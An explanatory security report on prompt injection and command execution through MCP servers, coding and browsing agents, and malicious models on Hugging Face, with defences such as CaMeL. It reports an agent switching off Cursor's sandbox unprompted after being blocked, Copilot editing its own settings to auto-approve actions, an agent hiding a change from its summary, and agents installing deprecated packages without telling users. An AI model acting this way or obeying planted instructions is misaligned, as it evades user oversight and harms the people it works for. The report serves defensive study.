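OX proposed several changes to the kits, and some would help more than others. One was a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, which developers would have to switch on. OX's example includes this setting even for an ordinary server with a fixed command. If every local server needed it, developers would probably copy the line without thinking. OX also suggested an allowlist of commands, but the bypasses in Upsonic and Flowise show that an allowlist fails if it covers only the program's name.

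OX's best proposal is for the developer to write complete commands in advance and let users choose from them. An outsider then controls neither the program nor its arguments. This suits a web service that offers a few known servers, but it would not work for a desktop application whose users want to add any local server, so it would be hard to require in every kit.

In the MCP revision released on 28 July 2026, about three months after OX's report, the client still launches a stdio server by running a command.

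### Asking the user to approve a server

On a desktop, the user normally approves the launch command, but this protects them only if they can see what the command does. MCP's security guidance requires clients that let people install a local server with one click to show the exact command with all its arguments, warn that it will run code, and wait for the user's approval before running anything.

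A client can follow much of this rule and still hide important settings. Oasis Security's *Envade* (2026) describes a flaw in the installation window of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The window showed five fields of a server's configuration but left out others, including `env`, which sets environment variables. Programs read these variables when they start, and some variables can change which code a program loads. An attacker could publish an installation link with a harmless-looking command and a dangerous hidden setting. One click on the link was enough to run the attacker's code. The guidance requires clients to show arguments and parameters but does not mention environment variables by name, so developers could easily miss them.

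Even when the client displays the full command, the user can't tell whether the server is malicious, because `python weather_server.py` looks the same whether the file reports the weather or steals passwords. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company Apiiro found two fake servers on GitHub that installed malware as soon as a client started them. The malware ran before the model called any tool, so asking the user to approve each tool call would not have stopped it.

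Online directories of MCP servers don't reliably screen out malicious entries either. OX submitted a malicious test entry to 11 of them, and nine accepted it. OX recommends installing servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's official registry.

MCP's guidance also recommends that clients run local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, which limits the damage if the user approves the wrong server. But clients are only required to ask for approval, not to use a sandbox, so a client can meet the requirement and still give a new server all the user's permissions.

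### Sign-in addresses that run commands

A remote server can run code on the user's computer if the client handles its responses carelessly. The known cases mostly involve signing in. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets people log in through their browser without giving their password to the application. The server sends the client the address of the login page, and the client opens it. An attacker who controls the server can therefore choose text that the client passes to the operating system.

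The best-known example is CVE-2025-6514, a vulnerability in mcp-remote. This program runs on the user's computer and lets AI applications that can connect only to local MCP servers exchange messages with remote ones. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) reports that a malicious server could supply a login address that made mcp-remote run a command. JFrog's demonstration opened the Windows calculator.

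The flaw in mcp-remote has a severity score of 9.6 and affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. BeyondMachines, a security news site, counted more than 437,000 downloads of the software at the time. JFrog advised users to upgrade to version 0.1.16, avoid untrusted servers and connect over HTTPS. HTTPS prevents someone on the network from replacing the login address, but it doesn't protect users from a malicious server operator.

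Other clients had similar problems. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) describes how researchers opened the calculator through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reports that many clients did not check login addresses. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* traces flaws in Google's Gemini CLI and the desktop application Cherry Studio to a shared package called `open`, which opens web addresses in a browser. On Windows, the package passed the address to PowerShell, which could interpret part of it as a command. Both developers fixed the flaws after Obsidian reported them.

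MCP's guidance now has two rules for this step:

- Clients must accept only `https` addresses, or `http` for a login page on the same computer during development.
- They must not use a shell to open the address.

The first rule blocks addresses that point to a program on the user's disk, like the one in JFrog's demonstration. The second is necessary because a valid `https` address can contain characters that have a special meaning to a shell.

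### The OpenCode flaw and its missing CVE

On 19 October 2026, the security company Pillar Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains how an attack would work.

1. The developer adds a remote MCP server to OpenCode.
2. The developer starts the sign-in, and the server supplies the address of a login page.
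3. On Windows, OpenCode passes the address to an old version of the `open` package.
4. The package builds a PowerShell command around the address without neutralising its special characters.
5. PowerShell runs the part of the address that the attacker wrote as a command.

The flaw also affects the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows. OpenCode on macOS and ordinary Linux is not affected because it opens the browser without a shell. Adding the server or starting a session is not enough to trigger the flaw.

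Someone had reported the risk in `open` in 2023, and its maintainers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode still used an older release. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed the flaw by updating `open` in OpenCode 1.18.33. It also added a check that the address uses HTTP or HTTPS, but that check alone would not have stopped the attack. Pillar recommends passing the address to the browser as a separate argument (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The same fix applies to the file converter in the previous section.

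Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8, which seems slightly too high. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw can only score 9.8 if the victim doesn't have to do anything, but here the developer has to start the sign-in. Counting that step would lower the score to a still serious 8.8 if nothing else changed.

Anomaly did not request a CVE or publish an advisory. Its security policy places MCP servers that the user configures "outside our trust boundary". Anomaly also told Pillar that malicious servers fall outside its threat model, the set of attacks a developer intends to defend against.

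This argument makes sense for a local server, whose code already runs with the user's permissions. An attacker who controls that server gains nothing from a flaw in the client. A remote server has no such access, and a developer who connects to one doesn't expect its operator to be able to run commands on their laptop. A server that is safe when the developer adds it may also become dangerous later, if an attacker takes it over or its web address changes hands. Under MCP's own guidance, clients must defend against malicious servers, and the rule against using a shell covers this case.

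Companies use vulnerability scanners to find software that needs an update, and most scanners rely on public records. Without a CVE, they won't flag the affected versions of OpenCode, 1.0.137 to 1.18.32, so administrators now have to check the version number on each Windows computer themselves. The fix came out on 28 September, three weeks before Pillar's disclosure, but users had no particular reason to install it because the release notes did not mention a security problem and the code change appeared as routine restructuring.

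### Servers that pass on dangerous arguments

A non-malicious MCP server can also run an attacker's command if prompt injection leads the model to send it harmful arguments and the server handles them unsafely. The underlying mistakes are the same as in the calculator and the file converter.

Anthropic's official server for git had three security flaws. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, one was an argument injection, another let a tool bypass a check on file paths, and the third involved creating new git repositories without restriction. The security company Cyata ran arbitrary code by combining these flaws with Anthropic's separate server for reading and writing files. A company that reviewed each server separately could have missed this attack.

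Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic fixed them that December in an update to the git server. Some of Anthropic's other reference servers, which it published as examples for developers, no longer receive updates.

In November 2026, Glow Labs reported that coding agents still install these old servers. Its researchers read transcripts of real sessions in which an agent suggested or installed a deprecated server, one that its owners advise people to stop using. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a typical case, in which a developer asks an agent to set up an MCP server for GitHub and the agent installs Anthropic's old one, even though GitHub maintains its own.

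In 98% of the sessions, the package name apparently came from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. These figures don't measure how often agents choose a deprecated server, because Glow examined only sessions where one came up. The problem occurred in several coding tools and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow found four high-severity flaws in the old servers. The worst is in the server for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. A prompt injection can make the agent use this server to start any program on the computer instead of the browser. Even if the user approved only web browsing, the coding tool applies that approval to this call. A safer server would choose the browser itself and let the model supply only the page's address.

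The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope. They had archived the server in May 2025 and won't fix the flaws. As with OpenCode, these have no CVEs. Glow had seen no attacks that used them.

The deprecated packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025 from npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages. The total includes repeat downloads and covers all the packages, not just the Puppeteer server, but it shows that people still use them. The old GitHub server alone had 185,239 downloads in one recent week.

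A deprecation warning on npm may not help much. In one session, the agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. The owners can't easily remove the packages either, because npm allows removal only if a package has a single owner, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and has no other public packages depending on it. The old GitHub server doesn't qualify because it has six owners.

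Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen says that only a fix from the packages' owners would protect people who keep using the old servers. Makers of coding tools could refuse to install deprecated servers, but each would have to do so. Companies can act sooner by searching their MCP configuration files for deprecated packages whose names begin with `@modelcontextprotocol` and replacing each with a server from the company that runs the service it connects to, if that company offers one.

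## How can a coding or browsing agent be made to run an attacker's command?

A coding agent constantly has to run shell commands, which a calculator tool should never do. It installs packages, starts tests and edits files, usually with the developer's own permissions. Blocking every command would make the agent useless, so its safety depends on who chooses the commands. The user may approve each one, or the agent's settings may allow some in advance. An attacker can also influence the choice by writing text that the model reads.

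### From a bug report to a command

Most attacks on coding agents follow the same path.

1. The attacker puts text where an agent will find it, such as a project file, a bug report or a web page.
2. A developer gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent reads the text along the way.
3. The model treats part of the text as an instruction.
4. The agent runs a command, or it edits a settings file that makes another program run one later.

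The security company Tenet tested this path in June 2026 with fake error reports. Many companies use the service Sentry to collect error reports from their software, and Tenet found 2,388 organisations that had exposed the address their software sends these reports to. Tenet's fake report included a "Resolution" section with a command that installed and ran a harmless test package. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex all ran the command in Tenet's test environments, and Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code.

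The attacker's text can look ordinary. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked agents to check an unfamiliar software project for security problems. The project's README, the file that explains how to use the software, included a recommendation to run a security script. The agent ran the script as part of the check, and the script started the attacker's program.

Sometimes an attacker can exploit instructions that a company wrote itself. Some websites publish a file called `llms.txt` to guide language models through their documentation. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a search of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 sites, such a file mentioned a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of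 these names and published packages that contacted their server when someone ran them. The first contact came within an hour. A filter for prompt injection would probably have missed this, because the instructions were the companies' genuine documentation.

### Copilot and Cursor: editing the agent's own settings

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant in code editors such as Visual Studio Code. In 2025, it asked for approval before running a shell command but could change project files without asking. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by a researcher who found the flaw, explains how an attacker could use those file changes to get around the approval step (CVE-2025-53773).

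A prompt injection in a source file or web page led Copilot to add one line to the project's settings. The line switched on an experimental feature that approved all of Copilot's actions automatically. The change took effect immediately, so Copilot could run the attacker's command without asking for approval. In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator.

Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025 and released a fix in August. At least two other researchers had found the same flaw, which suggests it wasn't hard to find. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) gives a severity score of 7.8 and lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. The demonstration used VS Code, a different product, so administrators who rely on this record alone could overlook old copies of VS Code.

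Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, had a similar gap (CVE-2025-54135). It required approval to edit an existing dotfile, a file that often holds settings and has a name starting with a dot. But it did not require approval to create a new one, according to GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025). If a project had no MCP configuration file, a prompt injection could make the agent create one containing the attacker's launch command.

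Aim Labs, which found the flaw, describes a more serious problem. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) explains that Cursor saved a suggested edit to disk before the user had accepted or rejected it. Cursor also started any new server in the configuration file immediately, so the command ran even if the user then rejected the edit. In Aim's example, the injected text was a message in a public Slack channel, and the command only created an empty file.

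Aim reported the flaw on 7 July 2025. Abu gives 1.3 as the fixed version, but the public record gives 1.3.9, which is the safer minimum. GitHub rated the flaw's severity at about 8.6, assuming a complicated attack by someone who already has limited access. The US government rated it 9.8, assuming an easy attack by someone with no access.

Neither repair covers every file that can start a program. Embrace The Red also mentions task files, MCP configurations and the settings of other agents that work on the same project. If a developer uses two agents, one could therefore loosen the other's restrictions. It is safer to require approval for every change to such files, even if the agent may edit the rest of the project freely.

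### AutoJack: a web page that bypasses the model

A browsing agent can expose a computer to attack even if its model ignores every instruction on a web page. Microsoft (2026) demonstrated this in June with AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio. Developers use AutoGen Studio to try out agents built with AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent systems.

AutoGen Studio runs as a small web service on the developer's computer, and a development version could start MCP servers on request. The attack had four steps.

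1. The developer asks a browsing agent on the same computer to summarise a page.
2. The agent's browser opens the page and runs the script in it, as browsers normally do.
3. The script connects to AutoGen Studio and includes a launch command in the address.
4. AutoGen Studio runs the command under the developer's account.

The script sends the command directly, so the model receives no request that it could refuse. An attacker might use prompt injection to lead the agent to the page, but the attack also works if a user asks the agent to summarize the page.

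AutoGen Studio let attackers run commands through an agent by accepting any program as an MCP server. It also skipped the login check for MCP connections, even if the developer had turned on logins for everything else. The one remaining protection was a rule that accepted connections only from pages on the same computer. Microsoft says the agent's browser satisfied this rule because it ran on that computer. This explanation seems incomplete, since a browser normally reports which site a page came from, wherever the browser is running.

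The vulnerable code was never released on PyPI, so it affected only the few developers who built the program from GitHub before the fix. AutoGen Studio now stores the launch command itself and accepts only a random identifier from the connection. The connection must also pass the login check.

Other software may have the same weakness, because developers often assume that only the user can reach a service on the user's own computer. Microsoft recommends that such services require a login and that browsing agents run under a separate user account or in an isolated environment.

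### A planted AGENTS.md file

`AGENTS.md` is a text file in which developers write standing instructions for coding agents, such as which tests to run. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a malicious `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was disguised as engineering guidelines and was meant to make Codex install a malicious package.

A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. The operating system warns the user before running a downloaded program, but an `AGENTS.md` file is only text, so no warning appears. Forever reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine, mostly with a harmless package that opened the calculator. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports these results:

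| Agent | Effect of the planted file | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Changes its settings, then installs and runs the package | Over 90% |
| Claude Code | Redirects its messages to the attacker's server | About 50% |
| Claude Code | Runs the attacker's code in the same session | About 20% |

The first two rates measure different outcomes, so they don't show that Codex is nearly twice as easy to attack. Forever also wrote a separate file for Claude Code because the approach that worked on Codex failed there. The percentages are rough, come from one security company, and could change with the next version of either model.

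According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Codex added an MCP server to a computer-wide configuration file, so every later Codex session started the attacker's server, whichever project the user opened. With Claude Code, the redirected messages contained the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account. The attacker's server could also impersonate the language model and send back its own tool calls.

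Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions file in its folder. That may be true of the file itself, but the companies could still make this attack harder by having agents ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder, where few genuine projects belong, and ask for the user's approval before making any change that affects other projects.

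About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder, though its customers may not be typical. Users can easily avoid the risk by starting agents only in a project's own folder. Forever also advises users to read any `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` file (Claude Code's equivalent) that they didn't write, and to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers.

A malicious software package could also plant the file. NVIDIA demonstrated this with a compromised library that wrote an `AGENTS.md` file when it detected Codex. The file made the agent add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and omit the delay from its summary of changes. OpenAI replied that the attack added little to the danger of a compromised library. That is mostly fair, since the library's code was already running on the computer, but a change that seems to come from the developer's own agent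 may be harder to trace.

### How much permission prompts help

A permission prompt, which shows the user a command and waits for approval, can stop an attack even after the model has accepted the injected text. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his test attacks on Copilot better than other models did, but he could still trick it reliably. He wrote that people needed to monitor the model's actions carefully, The Stack reports.

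When Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode for Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the prompts. But someone who has approved dozens of safe commands in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. A better measure of attention would be how often users approve a harmful command hidden among ordinary ones.

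An approval prompt also helps only if the user can see what the command will do. A flaw in Cursor's built-in browser let a web page show a button labelled "Start setup" while hiding a different command for the agent behind it. The agent asked to run that command, and the developer could approve it with one key. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) also reports that when Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not always work, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

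Checking commands one at a time can also miss a harmful combination. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents that process proposed code changes automatically. In one attack, the agent ran commands that looked safe, then posted their output in a public discussion, as it normally did. The output contained secrets. Meged said in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that neither decision was wrong on its own.

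To reduce interruptions, some agents use a classifier, usually another language model, to approve routine commands and ask the user about the rest. A classifier doesn't get tired as a user does, but an attacker can mislead it too. The AI Now attack worked on agents set up this way, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that no approval window appeared before the malicious program ran.

### Why command allowlists leave gaps

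Many agents let users set an allowlist of commands that can run without asking for approval. An allowlist works well for PyTorch's restricted loader, which permits only a few functions that developers can examine. Shell commands are harder to restrict because many ordinary development tools are designed to start other programs.

| Permitted command | What else it can run | Where that code comes from |
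|---|---|---|
| `git status` | A program that watches for changed files | The repository's git settings |
| `npm test` | Whatever command the project calls its test | `package.json` |
| `pytest` | Python test functions and setup code | Test files in the project |
| `make` | The commands for building the project | The project's `Makefile` |

The security company Manifold Security showed that `git status` can start another program if the repository's settings name one. Someone might allow the command because it appears only to list changed files. Downloading a project with `git clone` doesn't copy the repository's settings, so the attack requires a folder that arrives another way, such as in a zip file or on a shared drive. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* repeats Manifold's advice to inspect `.git/config` before using an agent on such a folder.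 Makers of agents can also disable this way of starting programs whenever the agent calls git.

The other three commands are harder to make safe because their purpose is to run code from the project, which the agent may be able to change. If a developer lets the agent edit project files and run `pytest` without approval, a prompt injection could lead it to write a harmful test and then run it without breaking any rule. For an agent with both permissions, the allowlist mainly reduces accidents and interruptions. Only a sandbox would limit what the test can do.

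The agent also has to enforce the list. Meged found that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, did not apply a restriction its operator had configured. Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.

### What workspace trust asks the user to judge

Code editors and coding agents often ask whether the user trusts a project folder before applying its settings or starting its tools. VS Code calls this Workspace Trust. The answer applies to every file in the folder, including ones the user has never opened.

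This judgement is difficult at the time the user has to make it. Someone who has just downloaded a project can't know whether it is safe without reading it, and may want the agent's help reading it. In the AI Now test, the user asked the agent for a security check. The judgement can also become outdated. According to Help Net Security, Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Codex would therefore also follow an `AGENTS.md` file that arrives there a month later.

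Software companies sometimes treat a user's decision to trust a project as consent to much more than running it. Forever found that a web page stored in a project could read private files elsewhere on the disk if a developer opened it in the built-in browser of VS Code, Codex or Claude Desktop. The stolen files could include passwords and login keys. Microsoft and Anthropic both rejected Forever's reports because the user had trusted the project, although Anthropic accepted a report from another company, Noma Security, a day after Forever's. VS Code and Codex still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

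Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that the prompt provides "zero protection", because an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, so everyone accepts. He is probably right about people who want to start work immediately. But the prompt can help a cautious user who only wants to read the files, if the software waits for the answer. The security company Check Point found that Claude Code had not always waited. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that a setting in a project could run a command as soon as the agent opened the folder, and that another file could start an MCP server without a warning. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

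Waiting for the answer still doesn't protect a user who trusts the wrong project. It also doesn't protect against instructions that the agent later reads in ordinary files, such as the README in the AI Now test.

### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading the text

Filters that look for malicious instructions offer limited protection. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* cites a January 2026 review of 78 studies, which found that attackers can get past many published defences by adapting their text to them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. CaMeL instead assumes that injected text may fool a model, and keeps any model that reads untrusted text from choosing the actions.

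Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Anna's latest email.

1. One language model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. The program finds Anna's email, extracts an address from it, fetches the notes and sends them.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program one step at a time.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second language model. This model reads Anna's email but has no tools, and can return only the requested piece of data.
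4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Here, it records that the address came from Anna's email and that only people at the meeting may read the notes.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. If the recipient may not read the notes, it stops or asks the user.

Text in Anna's email can't add a shell command to the program, because the first model never reads the email. The text could still make the second model return the wrong address. CaMeL depends on the policy to catch that, so someone has to write a suitable rule for each tool. If the rules are too strict, users will get frequent approval prompts and may start accepting them automatically again.

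The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks for agents. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. CaMeL also typically needed nearly three times as much input and output text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

A coding agent could lose much more of its usefulness under CaMeL. CaMeL works best when the user's request contains enough information to plan every step, but a programmer often asks an agent to find out why a test fails and fix it. The agent has to read the error message before it can decide what to do next, and the correct next step may be an instruction in the project's README. The agent can't do the task if text from the project is barred from influencing that choice, but allowing that influence gives the attacker back some control.

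The loss can be large for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before it saw the screen. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Injected instructions could not add steps to the plan, but an attacker could still change what appeared on the screen so that the agent followed the wrong branch. For example, a fake button might lead the agent to click something harmful during a step that the plan allowed.

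## Have attackers used these weaknesses?

Attackers have broken into servers through flaws in language-model software, and they have published malicious models for anyone to download. There is much less evidence that loading one of those models has harmed anybody. News reports often blur this difference, so it helps to separate three grades of evidence:

- In a demonstration, researchers attack their own test machines. AutoJack, which Microsoft's researchers built themselves, is an example.
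- A malicious file in public means that somebody has put an attack where strangers can find it. Perhaps nobody has opened the file, and the publisher may be a researcher.
- A confirmed victim is a person or organisation whose computer ran an attacker's code.

### Malicious pickle models

In 2024, JFrog found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell when someone loaded them. A reverse shell connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and runs whatever commands the attacker sends. The security company ReversingLabs found two more such models in February 2025 and named the technique nullifAI.

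Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains why PickleScan missed the two models. The publisher had packed the PyTorch files in 7z archives, which `torch.load` can't open directly, so a victim would probably have had to unpack them first. The pickle data also contained an invalid opcode partway through. Python would have called a dangerous function before reaching that opcode, but PickleScan reported only the error. Hugging Face removed both models and improved the scanner.

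It isn't clear who made the models. ReversingLabs' Karlo Zanki thought they looked like a test of a new method, since they didn't imitate any popular model. JFrog pointed out that researchers usually upload harmless code, whereas these would have given a stranger control of a real user's computer. Judging by screenshots of the repositories, nobody noticed the models for more than eight months.

A later pickle model is harder to explain as innocent. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a controlled test in which the model's files, when loaded, started a shell, read sensitive files, collected environment variables and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still open its page.

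### A fake OpenAI model

Two days after Ali's report, HiddenLayer found malware in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face at the time. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the publisher had imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The publisher's instructions told users to run a script that installed a password-stealing program on Windows. Because the attack relied on that script, the format of the weights made no difference.

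The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). Those numbers don't show how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer said the numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar script.

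Some reports of malware on Hugging Face have even less to do with models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator used the site only to store malware and stolen data.

### Mir2k's trojan after the last tensor

In November 2026, a security researcher found attackers using GGUF files, which have no instruction to call code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The security project Malspark published the scan, which found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

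One account, Mir2k, had published two of them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

1. On 22 November, Mir2k created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people expected other developers to release.
2. Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" language models with ordinary chat templates. Each file had a Windows program after the last tensor.
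3. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones added a hidden message in French that told the model to start every answer with a PowerShell command.
4. If a user pasted that command into PowerShell, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

Loading either file or chatting with the model did not run the trojan. Users had to run the suggested command themselves, as *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) also notes. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they ignored the extra data and the model worked normally. Safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but a malicious template beside the weights could still suggest a command that downloads a program.

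The trojan, ollie, stole passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers. It could also record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. In one of the two models, the attacker had compressed the program, which hid the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged neither file while it was online.

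Jinja's sandbox didn't stop the templates because they only added text to the conversation. A user could have avoided the attack by refusing to run a command they didn't understand, or by replacing the publisher's template with one they had checked.

### Timdedid's hidden instructions for agents

The other account, timdedid, tried to make the attack work without the user pasting anything. It published three identical copies of a small language model under different names. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the model to use a PowerShell tool to download and run a script from a hacked website.

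The attack could work only if the model was running inside an agent that had access to a shell and whose settings allowed the command. In an ordinary chat program, the model could only write about the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Researchers had demonstrated this kind of template before attackers used it. Düzgün credits Pillar Security with showing hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, about 16 months before the attacks on Hugging Face. A later study by Fogel and colleagues tested such templates, including some activated by a trigger phrase, on 18 models and four inference programs.

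### What the download figures show

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. They differed in what still had to happen before any of the attacker's code could run.

| Account | Models | Downloads | What had to happen after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The user pasted the model's command into PowerShell |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An agent with a shell followed the hidden instruction |

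Düzgün calls these downloads "victims" in the report's title, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected people could be far lower still, because anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that told the model to suggest the command. Some downloads may also have come from automated programs. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the total had risen to 2,807 by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five repositories. The same limits apply to that figure.

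Five malicious models among 3.27 million is about one in 655,000, compared with about one in 7,800 in MalHug's count from 2024. The lower rate doesn't show that Hugging Face has become safer, because MalHug's finds all used pickle, a related format or Keras, while Düzgün's were all GGUF files with malicious templates. A malicious pickle file could have been online that day without appearing in Düzgün's total.

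### An AI agent that leaked its own keys

On 24 November, JFrog reported another campaign, in which an AI agent apparently wrote, published and tested the malicious models. ThreatRoundup identifies the agent as ARTEX, which is designed to attack computers and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person who directed it.

The first repository supposedly contained a version of the language model Llama. Its code could reach a victim through three of the routes described earlier: a Python file named in `auto_map`, malicious pickle files and a chat template. The default settings of up-to-date Transformers and PyTorch would have blocked all three, but some servers run templates outside a sandbox.

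The malicious code ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. It collected passwords and keys there and saved them to the attacker's Hugging Face account, as it would have done with a victim's. The leaked data included the agent's API key, a database password and a list of its tasks. JFrog learned from the data that the agent was also running a phishing server.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader handled them. Five hours after the first model, it published one with no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about this repository, which had no pickle file to scan. The new code looked for folders and database settings that seemed to belong to one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

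Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from a real victim where the code would have sent it. This finding is more informative than a download count, though the attack lasted less than a day.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a confirmed attack in July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The attack exploited two weaknesses, one in custom code for loading datasets and one that let a dataset's configuration inject code through a template. The intruder then collected login credentials and reached several internal groups of servers. Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

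SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that OpenAI was responsible and came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement, so this was not an ordinary criminal attack. But an outsider's files had still run code at Hugging Face, which knows these risks better than most companies.

### Repeated attacks on Langflow

Evidence of hostile attacks is stronger for Langflow, the visual tool for building language-model applications. Many Langflow servers accept requests over a network, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a file. The best public record is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. An entry confirms that attacks took place, but it doesn't show who the victims were or how many there were.

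Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) describes the first well-known case. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, had a web address for checking Python code that users wanted to add to a workflow. Before version 1.3.0, this address ran code sent by anyone, without requiring a login. The NVD record shows that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025 and gave US federal agencies until 26 May to fix it. Premiere PC's *CVE-2025-3248*, a copy of the catalogue entry, also lists the flaw as known to be used in ransomware attacks.

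Attackers have since used several others, including these two:

| Flaw | How an attacker without an account could run code | Versions affected | Added to the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | By sending Python code in a workflow to a public web address | Before 1.9.0 | March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | By attacking a server with default settings | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | August 2026 |

The dates come from two articles by Paganini (2026), *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* and *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*. CSA Singapore also warned of reported attacks through CVE-2026-9198 in *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*. *CISA adds Langflow, Trend Micro bugs to KEV* mentions another entry, CVE-2025-34291.

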